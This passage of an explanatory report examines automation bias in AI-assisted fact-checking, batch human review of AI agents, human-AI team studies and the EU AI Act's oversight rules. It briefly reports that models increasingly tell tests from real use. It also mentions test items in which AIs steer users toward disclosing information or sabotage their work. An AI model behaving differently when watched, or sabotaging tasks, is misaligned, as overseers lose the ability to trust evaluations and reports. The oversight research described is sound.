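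The Co-FactChecker tests measured how well the system used feedback from someone who already knew the answer. A real fact-checker has to notice the AI's mistake first, and she sees its reasoning and verdict before she gives any feedback. In the DeepMind experiment, showing reasoning and verdicts led to the most over-reliance.

Two professional fact-checkers and three researchers also tried the system, each working on one claim for three rounds of feedback. Overall, they preferred editing to chat and found it took less effort. They rated how useful such collaboration is for speeding up fact-checking at 3.3 out of 5, where 3 meant "It has potential". One participant said the editor had misunderstood the feedback and sent the reasoning in a direction that was hard to correct. Participants also complained that the model treated the evidence it had retrieved as sufficient when it wasn't. Editing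 can't fix that unless the system searches again, a feature its developers plan to add. They did not measure how often participants accepted a wrong step.

### The cost in time and good advice

Whether it is worth protecting people from wrong advice depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. As an invented example, suppose that people who see the advice before judging are right 80% of the time when it is good and 50% when it is bad. Yan's odds ratios imply that people who judge first would be right about 77% of the time when the advice is good and 66% when it is bad.

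| AI accuracy | Sees advice first | Judges first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 71% |
| 83% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 77% | 76% |

Judging first would help a lot with a poor tool, make no difference with one that is right about 83% of the time, and slightly reduce accuracy with a better one. That reduction assumes that judging first lowers accuracy when the advice is good, and Yan's experiment was too small to confirm this. Fact-checkers may also lose less than Yan's participants did by rejecting good advice, because they can keep investigating.

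The time needed to judge before seeing the tool's output varies much more between tools. Noting an impression of a photograph takes a few seconds, so a checker has little reason to skip it before running a detector. Reaching an independent verdict on a complicated claim could take all day, and the assistant would then save no time on the original check. Evidence-only assistance is a better compromise for such claims, because the checker can use the AI's search and still reach her own verdict before seeing the AI's. She could also start by listing the sources she expects to need, which might help her notice if the search missed one, such as the household survey. Nobody appears to have tested evidence-only assistance combined with such a list.

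Newsrooms would also have to persuade staff to accept the extra steps. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that designs that force people to think often reduce over-reliance but make tools less usable and less satisfying. A fact-checker on deadline who finds the approved tool tiresome can open an ordinary chatbot instead, which would give her the verdict and the reasoning first.

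## What changes when AI does the whole check and a person reviews it?

A fact-checker who reviews finished AI checks spends her time looking for a few mistakes among many good answers, instead of looking for evidence. If the AI is accurate enough, a newsroom could publish far more checks this way and get a smaller share of them wrong. But no published study appears to have measured how many of an AI agent's mistakes professional reviewers catch.

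### An agent that works overnight

In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, described running a fact-checking agent overnight on 82 photos circulating on X. One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game San Andreas. The agent found a report of a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also spotted Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found an announcement that the Xbox edition would be released in June 2005.

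Caulfield went through all 82 checks and judged them far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do, but he still wrote that the work "requires human validation". The agent couldn't read SynthID, a watermark that some AI image generators add, so he ran that test himself on a couple of pictures, which took about thirty seconds.

Caulfield's examples are good evidence of what an agent can do, because anyone can open the interview and the announcement and repeat the check. They are much weaker evidence of how often the agent is wrong, since Caulfield built it, chose the examples and gave no error rate.

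He predicts that the profession will thrive, but that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will supervise a largely batched, AI-driven process. *The future of fact checking in the algorithmic society* links the growing use of AI to deep funding cuts at fact-checking organisations since early 2025.

Fact-checkers had described a more limited role for AI a few months earlier. Fengler reported that a panel at the Dortmund conference concluded that fact-checkers use AI for efficiency but not to automate journalistic decisions. The two positions are closer than they sound, since someone who approves 82 finished verdicts in one short sitting can still say that a person made each decision.

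Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several election cycles, ran into more practical obstacles with the bot she describes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). The bot drafts corrections for Community Notes, the X programme in which users write and rate notes on misleading posts, and she approves every draft herself. State and local government websites often block bots, and an election official may explain an incident on Facebook, where a person can read the explanation but the bot may not be able to retrieve it. If a rumour is fresh, the bot may find nothing to retrieve until somebody who knows the circumstances has investigated.

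Andrew Dudfield's review of Full Fact's past work supports the same conclusion, since the vast majority of its checks involved new information. Caulfield's prediction is therefore more plausible for viral photos, many of which turned out to be variations on old ones, than for claims nobody has investigated. Because the prediction covers "every fact-checker", it would also have to hold for organisations that don't let staff gather evidence with generative AI.

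### How often current systems are wrong

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is the most useful comparison with older methods. NPR, an American broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard to choose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and write two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. An example of the second kind is "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a monastery that Russia had shelled. In July 2026, the researchers put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

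*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots clearly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge them at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). Search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%), where the only relevant links repeated the falsehood. The test covered only 15 stories, so the gap between chatbots and search engines is less certain than these totals suggest. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both.

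That leaves roughly 30 chatbot answers that were partly right. In one, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it; the claim had appeared in a video impersonating the magazine. Only in the sixth paragraph did Meta AI warn that it couldn't find official confirmation. If a newsroom counts such answers as errors, the chatbots' error rate rises from 7% to about 25%.

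Google objected that the questions were rare and did not represent normal use. That is a fair point about the public, but fact-checkers routinely ask about false stories.

Other audits from 2026 found higher error rates:

- NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.
- Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).
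- A review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides found chatbots getting basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%, as reported by Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*.

These percentages measure different things. A long answer with one wrong date counts as an error in Forum AI's figure but could pass NPR's test, because NPR checked only the gist. The 39 major errors that Full Fact (2026) collected can't be turned into a rate without the number of questions asked.

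Full Fact has also started testing chatbots more systematically. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots repeatedly gave out-of-date information and left out caveats, such as when they presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

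All these tests used consumer chatbots, which may do worse than a system built for fact-checking. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, compared such a system's verdicts with those of seven professional fact-checkers on 174 claims less than 24 hours old. The system searches the web, uses LLMs to assess what it finds, and labels a claim as supported if a large enough share of the evidence backs it.

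For supported claims, the program's F1 score was 0.83 out of 1. It rose to 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers all agreed, so some of the gap between the program and the fact-checkers reflects disagreement among the fact-checkers themselves. With a stricter setting, the program's precision was 0.88, meaning the fact-checkers disagreed with about one in eight of its "supported" labels. The study only compared two sets of verdicts, so it doesn't show how many of the program's mistakes the fact-checkers would have caught if they had reviewed its work.

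### Counting the errors that get through

The number of errors a newsroom publishes depends on three things:

published errors = number of checks × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that the reviewer misses

If 5% of Caulfield's 82 checks were wrong and a reviewer caught half of the mistakes, about two errors would be published (82 × 0.05 × 0.5). The table varies both rates, and all the figures are invented.

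| Share of the 82 checks that are wrong | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Two errors in 82 checks may be a lower error rate than the newsroom had before. But if the agent ran every night, it would do about 30,000 checks a year, leading to about 750 published errors. A team that published 500 checks a year by hand and got 4% of them wrong would publish 20 errors. The batch process would lead to far more corrections, complaints and perhaps lawsuits, despite its lower error rate.

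Time limits how many errors a reviewer can catch. One person reviewing 82 checks in an eight-hour day would have less than six minutes for each. If a careful review took 15 minutes, all 82 reviews would take more than 20 hours.

Reviewers also take longer to find each error when errors are rarer. At 15 minutes a check, a reviewer who never missed an error would work for about five hours to find each one if 5% of the checks were wrong, and 25 hours if 1% were. An editor short of money might reasonably ask whether the reviewer's time would be better spent on something else.

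It also becomes harder to tell how well the reviewer catches mistakes. If she flags two in a batch, there may have been only two, or there may have been eight. An editor could plant known mistakes and count how many she catches, as with claim matching. But if she caught five out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, and even 20 out of 40 would only narrow the range to about 34–66%. The planted mistakes would also have to resemble the agent's real ones, and a missing source is harder to plant and to catch than an absurd date.

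### Do people pay less attention when errors are rare?

The calculation so far assumes that a reviewer catches the same share of errors however many there are. She may become less alert if she rarely finds one, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

As the AI's errors become rarer, a reviewer might learn to ignore her own doubts because a smaller share of them are justified. Suppose she becomes suspicious of 80% of the wrong checks and 10% of the right ones. If 5% of the checks are wrong, about three in ten of her suspicions are justified. If 1% are wrong, only about one in 13 is. Parasuraman and Riley described a similar effect in operators who learned to ignore alarms that were mostly false.

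Skitka's students missed many of the aid's failures in the cockpit experiments, but the aid failed equally often for all of them, so the results can't show whether rarer failures would have been harder to catch. An experiment on batch review would need to give fact-checkers the same kinds of mistakes at different rates and count how many they caught at each rate.

How much a loss of attention would matter depends on how good the reviewer was to begin with. If an AI agent gets 5% of 82 checks wrong and a careful reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes, she lets through about 0.4 errors per batch. With a better agent that gets only 1% wrong, the newsroom would publish more errors than before only if she caught fewer than 50% of them. For a reviewer who caught only half of the mistakes at the start, the better agent would reduce published errors even if she stopped reading the checks altogether.

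### Does using AI weaken people's own judgement?

A reviewer who rarely checks anything from scratch might also lose the skill. The main evidence comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), the month-long MIT experiment with news headlines and pictures. Its participants were 67 lay people in the United States and Britain.

Participants did three sessions, two weeks apart. In each, they judged four items as real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Then they judged new items without help. Before the sessions, the researchers had removed the six items out of 55 that the chatbot got wrong, so participants had little chance to learn when to doubt it.

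The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points while people were using it. But accuracy on new items fell 15.3 points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because people took more of the fake items for real.

Both measurements behind this decline were taken right after people had used the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, published in June 2026, described it as a decline "compared to before the study started". People's accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, is a better test of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7.

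Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains part of the larger decline, since people seemed to recover somewhat between sessions. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so participants may have lost interest over the month. The study is decent evidence that people judge news worse just after relying on a chatbot, but weak evidence that they permanently lose the skill.

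People may not notice that they are getting worse at spotting false news. About a quarter of participants came to feel that the chatbot was teaching them to spot it, while the group's unaided accuracy was falling.

Professionals may also lose skill when they rely on AI. Rani and colleagues cite a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using AI. Regular practice may protect fact-checkers, since the raters in the DeepMind study got better at unaided checking over time. A newsroom could therefore keep some checks entirely manual and compare the results with the agent's.

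The kind of help may matter too. Participants whose chatbot asked them guiding questions tended to do better on fake items afterwards (r = 0.29), though this was one of many correlations the researchers examined and could be due to chance. A reviewer who receives 82 finished checks from an agent gets no practice working through such questions.

### When it makes sense to accept the AI's verdict

Following a tool that is usually right is often sensible, and refusing to follow it can do harm. In *Keep talking and nobody decides*, Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues compared two levels of automation by asking 99 lay people (median age 22) to judge German-language posts on an imitation social network with help from two chatbots.

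Both chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and differed only in their opening message. One told people whether the post contained misinformation, using a word such as "probably" or "definitely". The other said there were many opinions about the post and offered to help.

People judged 82% of posts correctly with the first chatbot and 76% with the second, even though they sent more messages to the second. The paper doesn't split the results by whether the opening verdict was right, so the first chatbot's higher average could hide some over-reliance. The second chatbot opened without any evidence, so the study did not test evidence-only assistance. Mortaga and colleagues cite other research in which people working with an AI often did worse than the AI alone, because they mixed in their own judgement.

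The same could happen to a reviewer. Suppose an agent gets 95% of 82 true-or-false checks right, the reviewer would get 85% right working alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on about 15 checks, and the agent would be right on about 12 of those. If she overruled the agent whenever they disagreed, she would fix three or four mistakes and add about 12. If she investigated all 15 disagreements until she found the answer, fewer than one mistake would remain on average.

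A reviewer can be useful without being more accurate than the agent, but she has to be able to investigate. For the claim about Ukrainian soldiers, the answer named a reputable source, so she would need to search Le Point for the supposed article. For a rule that differs between England and Scotland, she would need to know that it might differ. For a rumour about a polling station, she might have to phone the election office. Caulfield told NPR that asking a chatbot to take a second look at the evidence usually improves its answer. That is an easy first step, but it wouldn't turn up information that an official hasn't published.

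She can't do all this in six minutes a check, so she has to choose where to spend her time. Research by Morgan Wack and others, reported by Abu-Fadel, suggests giving more of it to claims without an earlier fact-check. AI models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had already addressed, but only 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. If 60 of 82 claims had an earlier fact-check and 22 did not, error rates of 7% and 24% would produce about four mistakes among the 60 and five among the 22. She could compare the 60 fairly quickly with the earlier fact-checks, redo a few at random, and spend most of the day on the 22.

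## What does fact-checking show about human oversight of AI in general?

Fact-checking shows that people can improve on an AI's work if they can check it against independent evidence and make different mistakes from the AI. People who oversee AI in other fields often have less evidence to consult, so its errors may be harder to catch. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of some systems from December 2027, but most fact-checking tools probably fall outside that rule.

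### Why fact-checking is a favourable case

A fact-checker who doubts an AI's answer about unemployment can check it against the official statistics. She publishes her reasons, so readers can repeat her check, and she can correct a mistake later. Researchers can often establish the right answer too, so they can count how many of the AI's errors a person caught.

Other reviewers may lack some or all of these advantages. Suppose an AI agent has rewritten 5,000 lines of a hospital's appointment software, or proposed a plan for moving the hospital's records to a new system.

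| | Fact-check | Long code change | AI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Official records, original footage, witnesses | Tests, and what the program does when it runs | Often none until someone carries out the plan |
| Who can examine the reasons | Any reader | Usually colleagues | Usually the person approving it |
| Fixing a mistake | Publish a correction | Change the code, perhaps after some damage | May be impossible |

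A programmer can run the new code, which is quicker than phoning a statistics office. But tests find only the problems somebody thought to test for, and if the AI also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. The manager reviewing the plan has the least to check it against. She can ask the AI why it chose a particular weekend for the move, but the answer comes from the same system as the plan.

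Some overseers also have to consider that an AI may behave differently when it is being watched. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A good test result is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use.

In one automation bias trial covered in this report, people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when corrections took extra effort. Replacing a wrong date takes seconds, but rejecting an AI's plan may mean writing another one, so people reviewing plans are probably more tempted to accept mistakes. But a manager who knows she can't undo a decision may check it more carefully than a crowdworker checks a trivia claim. The fact-checking experiments are a warning for these other jobs, but they can't be used to predict how often people in them will miss AI errors.

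### Do people and AI do better together?

On average, people do better with AI than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which analyzed 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, covering 420 papers.

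Both reviews put very different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, which includes a small correction for small samples:

g ≈ (team's average score − comparison's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Team against a person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average team would outscore about 70% of people working alone. The second comparison is less certain in the newer review, because only 54 of its 451 experiments tested the AI alone.

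In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the papers for the update, read them and extract the results. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30. These are small samples of the 420 papers, but the update's result also agrees with the earlier review.

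How well a person and an AI perform together depends largely on which of them is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 review, human-AI teams outperformed the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better, but underperformed the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. As AI improves, it will presumably become the better performer on more tasks. The same paper describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians' expertise didn't ensure that they benefited much from a tool that was better at the task than they were.

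The trend over time is less clear. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022–23. The update found a loss again.

*AutoAnalysis* also found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, which is another reason not to assume that their results apply to professionals. Gains over people working alone were larger in experiments that included explanations, but explanations can still mislead people when the AI is wrong, as they did in Si's experiment. Teams did better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of the work. These patterns come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between them may explain the results.

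An average score can also understate the value of oversight when some mistakes are much more serious than others. A hospital might reasonably accept a slightly less accurate team of human and AI if the person reliably stopped the one mistake in a thousand that could kill a patient. Neither review's overall figure gives extra weight to such mistakes.

### Why the reviewer's mistakes should differ from the AI's

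However careful a human reviewer is, she can catch only the AI mistakes that she wouldn't make herself. The experiments by Si and Yan suggest that showing her the AI's verdict first tends to make her mistakes more like the AI's.

A serious objection is that people without help may be too inaccurate to be worth consulting. An invented example shows when this is true. An AI labels 100 claims true or false and gets ten wrong. The reviewer disputes every verdict she disagrees with, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's unless she has seen its answer.

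| Reviewer | Wrong verdicts disputed (of 10) | Right verdicts disputed (of 90) | Disputes that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges first, right 80% of the time | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Same person, sees the AI's verdict first | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Judges first, right 50% of the time | 5 | 45 | 10% |

If the first reviewer judges claims before seeing the AI's verdicts, she catches twice as many of its mistakes, but she also disputes 15 more correct verdicts, which somebody has to investigate. The reviewer in the last row is guessing. Only 10% of her disputes are justified, which is the same as the AI's error rate, so an editor would do just as well by rechecking 50 claims at random.

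As in batch review, a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful if somebody can investigate the answers she disputes and she is more likely to dispute a wrong answer than a right one.

### A test on 1,886 questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested both sides of this argument outside ordinary fact-checking. The researchers collected 1,886 questions that required specialist knowledge, web searches, reading long texts or spotting deception. More than 420 lay people and GPT-5-mini, a small model since overtaken by newer ones, answered them.

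On the 952 questions used for the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of the people was right 49.9% of the time. The researchers then used confidence scores to choose between the two answers, which raised accuracy to 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The study was far too small to tell such a gain from chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, compared with the roughly 15% expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. Their mistakes overlapped partly because some questions were hard for everybody. Even so, software that always chose the correct answer when either had it could have answered about 78% of the questions correctly. The confidence scores were too poor a guide for that. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong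 ones.

The mistakes made by people and GPT-5-mini differed more on some tasks than on others. In one set of conversations, people noticed an AI steering a researcher towards giving out an email address, while GPT-5-mini noticed suspicious links presented as educational resources. In another set, about AI agents that might be sabotaging their work, people recognised frauds familiar from everyday life, and the model caught wrong amounts in routine operations. Such differences are to be expected if AI abilities are "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues describe them, meaning strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easy ones.

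The web-search questions are the closest to fact-checking. People correctly answered 12 that the AI got wrong, all of them simple questions that a direct search could answer, such as which is the oldest film Catherine Deneuve produced. The AI was better at questions that required several linked facts. Twelve questions are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that human review is more useful when reviewers can check an outside record.

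Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with questions on which the AI had low confidence. They showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On 122 of these questions, accuracy changed as follows.

| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown the two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
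| Change in percentage points | +17.4 | +5.3 |

The first gain was statistically significant, but the second could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, and report that participants adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. But people shown the AI's answers did no worse on those questions than people without help, most of whom were also wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that the wrong suggestions made people less accurate. The margins of error are also wide enough that the two gains might not differ.

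The objection about unaided people holds for these 122 questions. Individuals working alone answered 28.4% of them correctly, and the AI answered 37.7% correctly. Replacing the AI's answers with one person's would have corrected about 15 of the 76 wrong answers but introduced errors in about 26 of the 46 right ones. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, people did beat the AI on the sentences it was unsure about, but they could look things up in a browser, and the sentences were probably easier for a lay person than graduate-level science. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might have given very different results.

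The study also tested a form of help that split each question into smaller ones and had people answer only those on which the AI had low confidence. This worked for some questions but failed completely on the 17 deception questions. Given a conversation about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about the gardening advice and none about whether the AI in the conversation was acting suspiciously. A fact-checker who opens only the links an assistant supplies can similarly miss what the assistant left out.

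### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, names automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider (the company that develops the system) must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only psychological bias it mentions.

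These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for most high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The start was delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

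The high-risk category closest to fact-checking covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. According to the European Commission's *Recital 62* page, the aim is to protect the right to vote from undue interference. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system belongs in this category only if influencing voters is its purpose, not just a possible effect. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives two examples of systems outside the category: software that monitors politicians' legislative activity and chatbots that give neutral information for election authorities. The examples don't mention fact-checking, but a tool that ranks claims or finds evidence for a newsroom is much closer to these systems than to targeted political advertising.

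There could be exceptions. A campaign's "fact-checking" chatbot would probably count as high-risk if the campaign had built it to win votes. A fact-checking organisation's public chatbot might also raise questions if it told users which party matched their views. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European pro-democracy network EPD interprets the draft guidelines as covering even general-purpose chatbots that lack safeguards against giving voting advice, and asks the Commission to say so more clearly. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

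Similar software for judges is treated more strictly. A system that drafts judgments is high-risk. But the Commission's examples exempt software that only points out factual questions missing from a draft the judge has already written, provided that it doesn't suggest the answers. Check4Facts also uses the tool only after the person has done their own work.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. If each reviewer missed 30% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, only 9% would get past both. But both reviewers start from the AI's proposed match, which could lead them to make the same mistake. Working in pairs didn't help the students in Skitka's study, though they weren't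 checking separately.

### Does naming a responsible person secure oversight?

Making one person responsible establishes who must answer for a mistake, but it helps that person catch the mistake only if they also have the time, evidence and authority to do so. Experiments on accountability had mixed results, and in Kupfer's recruitment study, telling people that they were responsible didn't make them check more thoroughly.

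Suppose a company asks one employee to approve 200 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, and a careful review takes ten minutes, so she can review only 48. Making her responsible for mistakes gives her a reason to send the other 152 back, if the company allows it. If she has to approve all 200, she will take the blame for mistakes that the company gave her no time to find.

The AI Act deals with part of this problem. Under Article 26, a deployer (the organisation using the system) must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. But Article 14 makes the provider responsible for making overseers aware of automation bias, even though the provider doesn't control their workload. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share this duty, and that providers may treat it as little more than a requirement to display a notice. Such a notice might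 have as little effect as the word "Verify" did in Skitka's experiment.

Overseers can also correct too much. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that, to comply with the Act, a provider might encourage people to doubt good outputs. The extra mistakes would harm the deployer, and might also harm a job applicant whom the AI had rightly recommended.

Regulators would struggle to prove automation bias in a single case, because an overseer who approved a wrong decision might have deferred to the AI or reached the same conclusion on her own. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest experts could look at records of how the work was done, including how long each decision took. Eight seconds on a 40-page file would be suspicious, but a long review doesn't prove that the overseer thought independently.

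Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision was. In one of their examples, the provider of a recruitment system treats a selection rate for women below 80% of men's as a sign of unfairness. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the ratio is 75%. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, and one more woman on the list would have removed the gap. It would be hard to show that approving the list was automation bias.

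Fact-checking organisations can test human oversight of AI more easily than some other organisations, because they can often establish the right answer later. They could record a fact-checker's view before she sees the AI's, recheck a sample of the verdicts she approves, and count how many of the AI's mistakes she caught. A hospital could test oversight of some code changes in a similar way, by planting known faults in them. But when its manager chooses a one-off plan, the hospital may never learn whether the rejected option would have worked better.
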